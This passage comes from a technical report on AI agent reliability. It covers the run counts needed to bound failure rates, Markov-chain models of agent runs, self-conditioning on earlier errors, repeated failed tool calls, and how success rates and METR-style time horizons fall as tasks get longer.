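If one run fails, the operator needs 473 runs in total to support the same 1 percent bound. An agent also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. One that fails in 0.5 percent of runs, half the permitted rate, has a 22 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it must fail no more than about once in 2,800 runs.

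Existing sets of labelled steps are too small for strict targets. Even if the experts had found no errors in Fan and colleagues' 8,509 steps, and the steps were independent, the upper bound on ε would be 0.035 percent, which would support a limit of only 28 steps at δ = 1 percent. Extrapolating from success rates on tasks of different lengths takes fewer runs, but the estimate depends on the curve the analyst chooses.

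### Fitting a Markov chain to recorded runs

A single ε treats all steps alike, although a retry after an error may be riskier than a first attempt. A Markov chain can represent such differences. It is a model in which a process moves between states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves, such as success or failure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method for fitting an absorbing Markov chain to recorded agent runs:

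1. Describe each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code.
2. Group similar steps into states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying.
3. Count how often the agent moves from each state to every other state, to success and to failure. Add one to each count so that no move has a probability of zero, then convert the counts to probabilities.
4. Test whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone, and whether the predicted number of steps to success matches the recorded runs. Reject the chain if it fails either test.
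5. Calculate how uncertain the probabilities are, given the number of runs.

Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving between the unfinished states, f the column of probabilities of moving from each one straight to failure, and s a row vector marking the starting state. Adding up every way to fail within d steps gives

P(failure by step d) = s(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1))f

The maximum depth is again the largest d that keeps this sum within δ. If there is only one unfinished state, each step fails with probability ε, and the agent cannot exit early to success, the sum reduces to the compounding formula, 1 − (1 − ε)^d.

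Adding one to each count noticeably raises the estimated failure rate when failures are rare. If the agent passes through one of a chain's five unfinished states 1,000 times without failing, the method still assigns that state a failure probability of about 0.1 percent. That is ten times the rate allowed for a 100-step run at δ = 1 percent, so measuring a rate that low with the chain still takes tens of thousands of steps.

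The method was tested on 400 simulated runs for each of seven agent frameworks. For each framework, a chain was fitted to half of the runs and its predictions were compared with the other half. The predicted probability of success by a given step was within 0.053 of the observed share for every framework, and the median framework's largest gap was 0.048. With only 200 runs in each test half, chance could account for much of these gaps. The predictions are accurate enough for rough comparisons between agents, but an error of five percentage points is too large for checking a 1 percent failure target.

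The simulated runs all came from absorbing Markov chains, so the test could not show whether real agents behave like such chains. A real agent's next step may depend on something that happened thirty steps earlier, but the check in step 4 goes back only two states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves for future work the tests on real runs from SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, and τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

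### When an estimate stops applying

An estimate of ε applies only to the combination of model, harness and tasks it was measured on. Zhao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 89 tasks in three harnesses, and its success rate ranged from 19 percent in MiniSWE to 40 percent in Terminus2. At 35 steps per run, these rates correspond to an ε of 4.6 and 2.6 percent. An operator therefore needs to measure ε again after changing the tools, the standing instructions or the way the harness compacts history, and after the provider releases a new model version, even under the same name.

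A different mix of tasks can raise the failure rate even if the agent's software stays the same. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents still solved 72 percent of software tasks but only 19 percent of computer-use tasks, where the environment gives less useful feedback. If agents made a first mistake equally often in both, almost three times as many runs with a mistake would fail in computer use.

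If an agent fails in 1 percent of software runs and 3 percent of computer-use runs, its overall failure rate rises from 1.2 to 2 percent when the share of software tasks drops from 90 to 50 percent. An operator who tested each type separately can calculate this in advance, but supporting a 1 percent upper bound on the failure rate for both types would take 299 runs of each without a failure.

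## Does the error rate change during a run?

For some language models, the error rate ε rises during a run, so an operator who measures it over the first 20 steps and then allows 100 may underestimate the risk of later steps. In a simple adding task from 2025, models that answered directly made more mistakes as the run went on, partly because their earlier mistakes were still in the input. Models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes, but prompting an ordinary model to write out its reasoning did not help. Later experiments on harder problems and on tool calls gave less consistent results.

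### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total that starts at zero and reports the new total. The words are the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs. With one word per turn, each turn is one iteration with one addition.

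Task accuracy at a given turn is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the total changed by the right amount since the previous turn, even if the previous total was wrong, so only new mistakes lower it. Suppose the correct total is 40, the model reports 52, and the next number is 10. A report of 62 counts as a correct turn, although the run has already failed.

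The first experiment used seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, prompted to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant error rate of 1 percent per turn would have stayed above 50 percent for 68 turns. Falling to 50 percent in 15 turns takes an average error rate of about 4.5 percent.

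The near-perfect accuracy on the first turn slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the total starts at zero and the model can answer by copying a number from the dictionary. Every later turn requires addition.

### Planting mistakes in the history

Turn accuracy also fell during the runs. The growing input might have caused this, since models often do worse on long inputs. The model's earlier mistakes, which stay in the input, might also have led to more mistakes. Input length and the number of mistakes both increase during an ordinary run, so to separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and chose what share of them was wrong.

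If all the planted answers are right, any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from something other than earlier mistakes, mainly the longer input. If accuracy at turn 100 drops further when more of the planted answers are wrong, the mistakes caused the further drop, because the input length is the same.

Accuracy fell both as runs got longer and as the input contained more of the model's own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy with length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted mistakes rose. This may be because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely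 to continue with another mistake.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell so fast. A run counts towards task accuracy only while it has no mistakes, so the model has no earlier mistakes of its own to condition on. For the same reason, self-conditioning can shorten a depth limit only through minor errors that don't make the run fail.

Two attempts to remove the effect had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck the previous total before each addition. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Showing Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns worked better. This is an easy fix for a running sum, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but a coding agent may still need something it read forty steps ago.

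### Reasoning before each answer

Prompting an ordinary model to write out its reasoning did not stop self-conditioning. The result was different for thinking models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. With thinking turned on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every planted answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever text it is given. Their harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started afresh on each turn, and the reasoning they inspected did not refer to earlier answers. The experiment doesn't show which reason matters more, or that a thinking model's error rate is constant. Sinha and colleagues report that their first experiment's results, including the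 loss of accuracy over many turns, also hold for thinking models.

They then tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not do more than six. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with thinking, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 9,750 additions.

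In an agent loop, all 2,176 additions would count as one iteration. The model received the whole list at once, called no tools and got no results back, so the figure is not evidence that an agent can run for 2,000 iterations. It shows that a single iteration can contain a lot of reliable work, which matters to a developer deciding whether to split a job into many small calls. The models tested date from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues warn that their results describe only those models.

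### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Other experiments suggest that reasoning does not always protect a model from earlier mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science and programming. Some inputs contained only the problem, while others also included one or two incorrect solutions and an instruction to check each one before writing a new solution. The table shows accuracy on ten hard problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition.

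| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy. GPT-5 dropped by at most about six percentage points on any of the four competitions that Cheng and colleagues used. With so few problems, small differences could be chance, but the weaker models' losses are far too large for that. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle where a program could compare the structure of solutions, answers written with the wrong draft in view resembled it more closely than answers written without it.

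Qwen3 thus ignored wrong totals in the adding task but not wrong drafts in mathematics. Differences between the tasks could explain this. A wrong total is one number, which the model can bypass by adding up all the words again. A wrong draft contains a plausible argument about a problem that is hard for the model, and the prompt includes an instruction to study it. A coding agent's history is more like the drafts, because it includes the agent's diagnoses as well as its results.

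Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its latest answer over several rounds, and accuracy fell from round to round. When the same model produced independent answers and a majority vote chose among them, accuracy rose with the number of answers. Repeated revision resembles an agent loop, except that the model has no tools or tests that could expose its mistakes.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

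When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the history so the model can try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this practice made very small models more likely to repeat the failed call.

The experiment used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan took correct calls and introduced typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name, so that every model faced the same failures. If C is the input before the failed call a, and C′ is the input after the harness has added the call and the error message, the corrective gain is

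G = ln P(a | C) − ln P(a | C′)

G was negative for all six models, which means that the record of the failure made them more likely to repeat the call. On average, the record multiplied the probability of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. When Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, including the correct one, its share of the probability rose from 6 to 54 percent. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, never produced the failed call before the failure but reproduced it exactly in 19 percent of cases afterwards.

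To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The model was still much more likely to repeat the call. Having the call in the input accounted for 83 percent of the total effect, while marking it as a failure made little difference. Shorter and longer error messages were about equally poor at preventing repeats. A message that quoted the failed call, as Python's error reports often do, roughly doubled the probability of a repeat. A second identical failure in the history multiplied that probability by about 28.

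Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 tasks with a limit of six steps and compared six versions of the harness.

| What the harness does with a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
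| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the call but prevents the model from generating it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses both the description and the block | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the call and the error message | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failure was by far the worst option. It returned the model to the exact input that had produced the bad call, and because greedy decoding has no randomness, the model usually made the same bad call again. A harness that samples tokens at random would have less of this problem.

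Blocking the call reduced repetition more than any other single change, but it did not help the agent solve more tasks. The instruction not to repeat calls did raise the success rate, though its effect on repetition was within the range of chance. With 24 tasks, the gap between 42 and 58 percent is only four tasks. Fewer loops also don't help much if the model can't do the task, and 18 percent of this model's actions were prose where the harness expected a call.

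It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. Within each model family, the larger model was less prone to repeat itself, and two of the six models never exactly repeated a failed call under greedy decoding. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero effect at 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the estimate.

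Larger models can get stuck too, at least within a single response. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if it repeated a 30-token passage at least 20 times. With greedy decoding on competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 37 percent of responses, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version in 76 percent. More randomness made loops rarer, but the smaller models still needed longer responses. Because the whole response is one iteration, a depth limit cannot stop this kind of loop. The harness also needs a limit on tokens per call.

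### When cleaning the history goes wrong

Removing old turns helped in the adding task, but deleting failures hurt Gumaan's agent. Each turn of the adding task brings a new word, so the model never sees the same input twice. Gumaan's agent had nothing new to work with after the deletion. A harness that removes a failed attempt therefore has to leave some sign of it. The note "[attempt 1 failed]" lowered the probability of a repeat as much as a longer description did.

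An error may also have changed something outside the history. Suppose a coding agent writes the wrong session timeout into `auth.ts`, and the harness then deletes the messages about that edit. The file is still wrong, but the model's input no longer contains any sign of the error. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) examined this situation, starting from 319 saved runs in which an agent had stored a wrong value and received confirmation that the write succeeded. Two other models continued each run from four versions of the history, which produced 2,552 continuations. The main finding was that removing an error from the history hurts when the error remains in the environment.

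A harness can also keep an error but change its apparent source. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) took wrong claims from models' own reasoning on school-level mathematics and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory file. The models rarely corrected the claims when presented as their own reasoning, but did so much more often when the claims were attributed to another source. The paper describes relabelling as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a robust defence.

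### Agents with real tools

Outside controlled experiments, it is much harder to tell whether one error causes the next. The 2024 SWE-agent paper reported that GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. The failure may have misled the model, but difficult edits are also more likely to fail repeatedly, which would produce the same pattern even if the model learned something from every error.

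Sinha and colleagues also read through annotated failures on three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48 percent on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation). An agent that can't do the task will also repeat its mistakes, so these percentages don't show how many runs would have succeeded with fewer errors in their history.

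Gumaan cites Yang (2026), who fitted a model to results on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software repair tasks, and estimated that the error rate was 7.1 times as high when the input still contained a failed attempt. Treating repeated attempts as independent overestimated the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 percentage points. This is the most direct estimate for real software work, but it comes from a fitted model rather than an experiment with planted errors.

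Not every error makes the next one worse. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors made by agents that operate websites and desktop programs, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents recovered from 52 percent of the errors. After recovering from one error, an agent recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5 percent of errors of other types. Agents may learn from a successful repair, or the errors that recur may be easy to fix, such as typing into the wrong box. These agents' histories contained a correction as well as a mistake, unlike the histories that Sinha and colleagues planted.

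Results from the newest models also leave the question open. For *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built tasks in real software with up to six segments, each starting from the state the last one left. A run ends when the model fails a segment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88 percent of the segments it reached and completed 47 percent of six-segment tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 percent and completed 16 percent.

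Those figures would fit the compounding formula whatever happened during the run. The averages are geometric means, so raising each to the sixth power always gives the overall success rate, apart from rounding (0.88⁶ is 0.46 and 0.74⁶ is 0.16). A model that passed every early segment and often failed the last one could have the same average as a model that was equally reliable throughout. Detecting a rising error rate requires comparing the segments with each other and checking that the later ones are not simply harder.

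### What a rising rate does to the depth limit

In the earlier example of a rising hazard, the limit for a 10 percent failure target fell from 105 steps to 37. The chance of a fatal error at the next step was

ε_t = 0.001 + 0.0001t

where t is the number of steps already taken. Over N steps, these rates add up to 0.001N + 0.0001 × N(N − 1)/2, and the limit is the largest N that keeps the sum at or below about −ln(1 − δ). How much the rise matters depends on the failure target.

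| Failure target δ | Limit at a constant 0.1% | Limit at the rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 7 |
| 10% | 105 | 37 |
| 50% | 692 | 108 |

A rising error rate makes little difference to an operator with a strict target, because short runs end before the rate has grown much. It makes a much larger difference at a 50 percent success rate, which researchers often use to compare models. A rising rate also changes how to convert a published 50 percent horizon into a step limit. Dividing by 6.6 is correct for a constant rate and a 10 percent failure target, but with the rising rate it would reduce a 108-step horizon to a limit of 16 steps when 37 would meet the target.

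An operator who tests only short runs would make the opposite mistake and set the limit too high. At this rising rate, 3.8 percent of 20-step runs fail, the same as with a constant error rate of 0.195 percent per step. Using that constant rate, the depth formula gives a limit of 53 steps for a 10 percent failure target, but about 17 percent of 53-step runs would fail.

The straight-line increase is hypothetical. Self-conditioning would more likely raise the rate when an error enters the history. Suppose each step has a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal error and a 2 percent chance of a minor one that stays in the input. Suppose also that the first minor error raises the chance of a fatal one to 0.7 percent per step, a sevenfold increase that is close to Yang's estimate. The limit for a 10 percent target is then 38 steps, by which point more than half of runs contain a minor error. Measuring ε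 only on error-free histories would give a limit of 105 steps, and assuming the higher rate from the start would give 14.

To choose between these limits, an operator can measure the fatal-error rate separately for steps with and without an earlier error in their input. Hard tasks produce more earlier errors and more fatal ones, so the comparison should use the same tasks for both groups. Ideally, the operator would plant errors in some of the histories.

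## How does success fall as agent tasks get longer?

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. In the largest public set of measurements, success drops faster than the compounding formula predicts among short tasks and more slowly among long ones. When researchers lengthen tasks by joining subtasks, success can collapse after they add just one. These results don't show how the risk of failure changes within a run, because the studies compare different tasks, and a longer task may be harder from its first step.

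### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times becomes the task's length. For the rest, METR uses an estimate.
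2. The agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80 percent.

If T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls, the curve is

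P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^b)

In May 2026 METR reported a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. The model's 80 percent horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent therefore shortens the feasible task by a factor of five or more.

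An operator cannot set a depth limit from these hours, because they measure how long tasks take people, not how many iterations an agent needs. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found in *Beyond pass@1* that document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take people just as long need 15 to 25. The horizon also doesn't measure the agent's running time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go.

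A long run can also consist of many short tasks. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. When an agent works through a queue of unrelated jobs, the horizon applies to each job separately, however many iterations the whole queue takes.

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

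### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

The 50 percent horizon then works like a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

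The model does not require tasks to divide into equal steps. In the model, an hour of work carries the same risk whether it is counted as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

At the time, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts that its 80 percent horizon would be 19 minutes, while METR had estimated 15. Ord judged that, across models, the constant-hazard curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He left a formal statistical comparison to later work.

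Human success fell more slowly. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. They completed more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks, compared with the roughly 6 percent expected at a constant hazard. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the curve may decline slowly because it averages over people of different ability.

### Hamilton's test of the constant hazard

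Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data in January with the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use for hazards that change with time. Written in terms of the 50 percent horizon, it adds one number, the shape k, to Ord's formula:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is Ord's. The hazard rises with length when k is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1.

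Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans, whose hazard therefore falls fastest. In February, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped constant hazard as the default assumption. Ord was persuaded because k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

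Ord describes the models' values as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range. At that value, the difference from a constant hazard looks like this:

| Task length | Success at constant hazard | Success at k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |

If the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, an agent will succeed more often on tasks longer than its 50 percent horizon than a constant hazard rate would predict. It will succeed less often than predicted on tasks shorter than the horizon, and high reliability is only possible on tasks well below it.

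Newer models have lower hazards at every task length, but k has changed little. If k stays the same, horizons at every success rate will grow by the same factor. The 99 percent horizon would then need about six doublings to reach today's 50 percent horizon if the hazard is constant (k = 1), and about ten if k = 0.6.

The data do not show that the Weibull curve is right. Hamilton compared it with the logistic curve for 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven. A joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the logistic. The logistic curve, which METR uses, also implies a falling hazard on long tasks, so that result doesn't depend on choosing the Weibull. The choice matters at the extremes, where the two curves give very different success rates.

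### From 50 percent to 99 percent

Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes, and an operator accepts a 1 percent failure rate. Solving the Weibull formula for the length at which success equals p gives

T_p = T₅₀ × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

For p = 0.99, the ratio of logarithms is 0.0145. At a constant hazard, the 99 percent horizon is 0.0145 × 60 minutes, or 52 seconds. If k is 0.6, raising the ratio to the power 1/0.6 reduces it to 0.00086, and the horizon is about 3 seconds.

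| Success required | Constant hazard | k = 0.9 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 17 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |

The two ends of Hamilton's range for leading models give 80 percent horizons that differ by a factor of two and 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of ten. At the human value of 0.37, the same 60-minute horizon would imply a 99 percent horizon of 0.04 seconds. No task is that short, so the curve can't hold at the shortest task lengths.

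These lengths are also too short to serve as depth limits. By Khanal and colleagues' figures for software tasks, one tool call corresponds to roughly two to four minutes of human work, so even 52 seconds would convert to no iterations. An agent that performs one short, well-defined action may still be far more reliable than a curve fitted mostly to longer tasks suggests.

The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. Ord calculates that the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon one twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, and Hamilton found that horizons differed by a factor of ten to a hundred at the highest reliability levels. Ord slightly favours the Weibull as the more plausible model but concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain".

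METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. If mistakes in the tests made 1 percent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could score only 99 percent. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves where failures are around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Strict failure targets are hard to verify for the same reason.

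### Two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5

The 80 percent horizon is an easier check because METR publishes it. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The table compares three models' published 80 percent horizons with those each hazard predicts. The last column gives the k that would reproduce both the 50 and 80 percent published horizons.

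| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% predicted, constant hazard | 80% predicted, k = 0.6 | k that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 44 min | 0.48 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 h 9 min | at least 2 h 25 min | at most 0.69 |

A constant hazard overestimates Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon by a factor of more than three. A k of 0.6 still overestimates it by about 60 percent, although the same value is too pessimistic for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord expected the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to produce a lower k, closer to that of humans, in Hamilton's analysis. Instead, its k was similar to other agents', and its overall hazard was close to that of humans. Ord found this puzzling and suggested that the data for any single model are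 noisy.

METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so they aren't independent measurements, and the k in the last column isn't estimated from the underlying runs. METR published the values for Opus 4.5 before it corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026. The table can show that no single conversion factor suits every model, but it can't show which curve is right.

For Opus 4.5, the estimated 99 percent horizon depends on the assumed curve. It is about four minutes under a constant hazard and 15 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Fitting both published horizons gives 2.5 seconds with a Weibull curve and 7 seconds with a logistic curve. An operator with a 1 percent failure target therefore learns almost nothing from the published horizons and has to test the agent on the tasks it will do.

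### Ten models on four lengths of task

To measure the decline more directly, Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks were divided equally among four ranges of the time a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and longer. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. One harness was a plain agent loop, and the other also let the model keep notes that stayed in its input. Keeping notes did not improve any model's performance on long tasks and reduced it for six of the ten.

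In the plain loop, average success was 76.3 percent on short tasks, 59.8 percent on medium ones, 50.5 percent on long ones and 52.1 percent on very long ones. Most of the decline came before the half-hour mark.

The paper nevertheless concludes that success falls faster than the compounding formula predicts. It treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long, so a model that completes a share p of short tasks should complete p² of medium tasks and p⁴ of long ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short tasks, which predicts 33.0 percent for long ones, but it completed 22.2 percent. For Mistral Nemo, the formula predicts 28.6 percent of medium tasks, but the model completed 12.1 percent.

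Applying the same calculation to all ten models gives a different picture. The table shows five of them, with the average of all ten.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long | Predicted for long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% | 74.5% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% | 33.0% |
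| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% | 45.6% |

On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than the formula predicts, while GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B did worse. On medium tasks, the average success rate was 59.8 percent, slightly below the predicted 62.1. If very long tasks count as eight times the length of short ones, the predicted average is 29 percent, far below the observed 52.1. Like the Weibull fits, these results show success falling quickly at first and then slowly.

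Even Qwen3 30B's shortfall may be due to chance. Its success rate on short tasks has a margin of error of 8.6 percentage points. Raising the low and high ends of that rate to the fourth power gives predictions from 20 to 51 percent, a range that includes the observed 22.2 percent.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed faster decline to positively correlated errors, arguing that an agent that has made one error tends to make more. But Maloyan's result for chains of agents implies that such correlation slows the decline when the error rate at each step is fixed. Success can fall faster than the formula predicts only if the error rate is higher in longer tasks or rises during a run.

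The paper's own data suggest that task difficulty contributes to the drop in success. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1 percent of short runs and 25 percent of very long runs before completing the first subtask. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2 to 11 percent. Errors carried over from earlier subtasks can't explain failures on the first one, so the first subtask of a long task is probably harder, or itself longer.

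The kind of work mattered as much as the length. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed subtasks. By this measure, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones. The document processing score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71, which fits the small number of tool calls those tasks need. The harness may account for some of the decline, because it stopped runs that reached a maximum number of steps, used up a token budget or kept repeating a call.

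Results on short tasks did not reliably predict which model would do best on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks but fell to fourth on very long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost equal on short tasks, at 74.7 and 75.8 percent, but 20 percentage points apart on very long ones.

### Lengthening a task on purpose

Comparing short and long tasks from a collection doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks an agent can already do. For operating-system and database tasks, they inserted extra steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as permission checks. For web and robot tasks, they joined separate tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted the lengthened tasks, and the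 analysis covers 3,132 runs.

Overall, 36.3 percent of runs succeeded, ranging from 24.1 percent on web tasks to 42.2 percent on robot tasks. In each domain, success fell sharply beyond a certain length instead of declining steadily. This drop came after very few additions to web tasks, but later for operating-system and database tasks.

The robot tasks have the clearest published figures. Two simulated arms had to move coloured cubes, and success fell at each of four increasing lengths:

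| Length | GPT-5 variants | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If each level had added one independent subtask as hard as the first, GPT-5's success rates would have been 93, 86, 79 and 74 percent. The actual decline is far steeper, so joining the subtasks must have made them harder. In one failed run, the agent tried to grasp a second cube while the same gripper still held the first. That mistake is impossible in a task with one cube. An error rate measured on separate subtasks would therefore exclude it, and a limit based on that rate would be too high.

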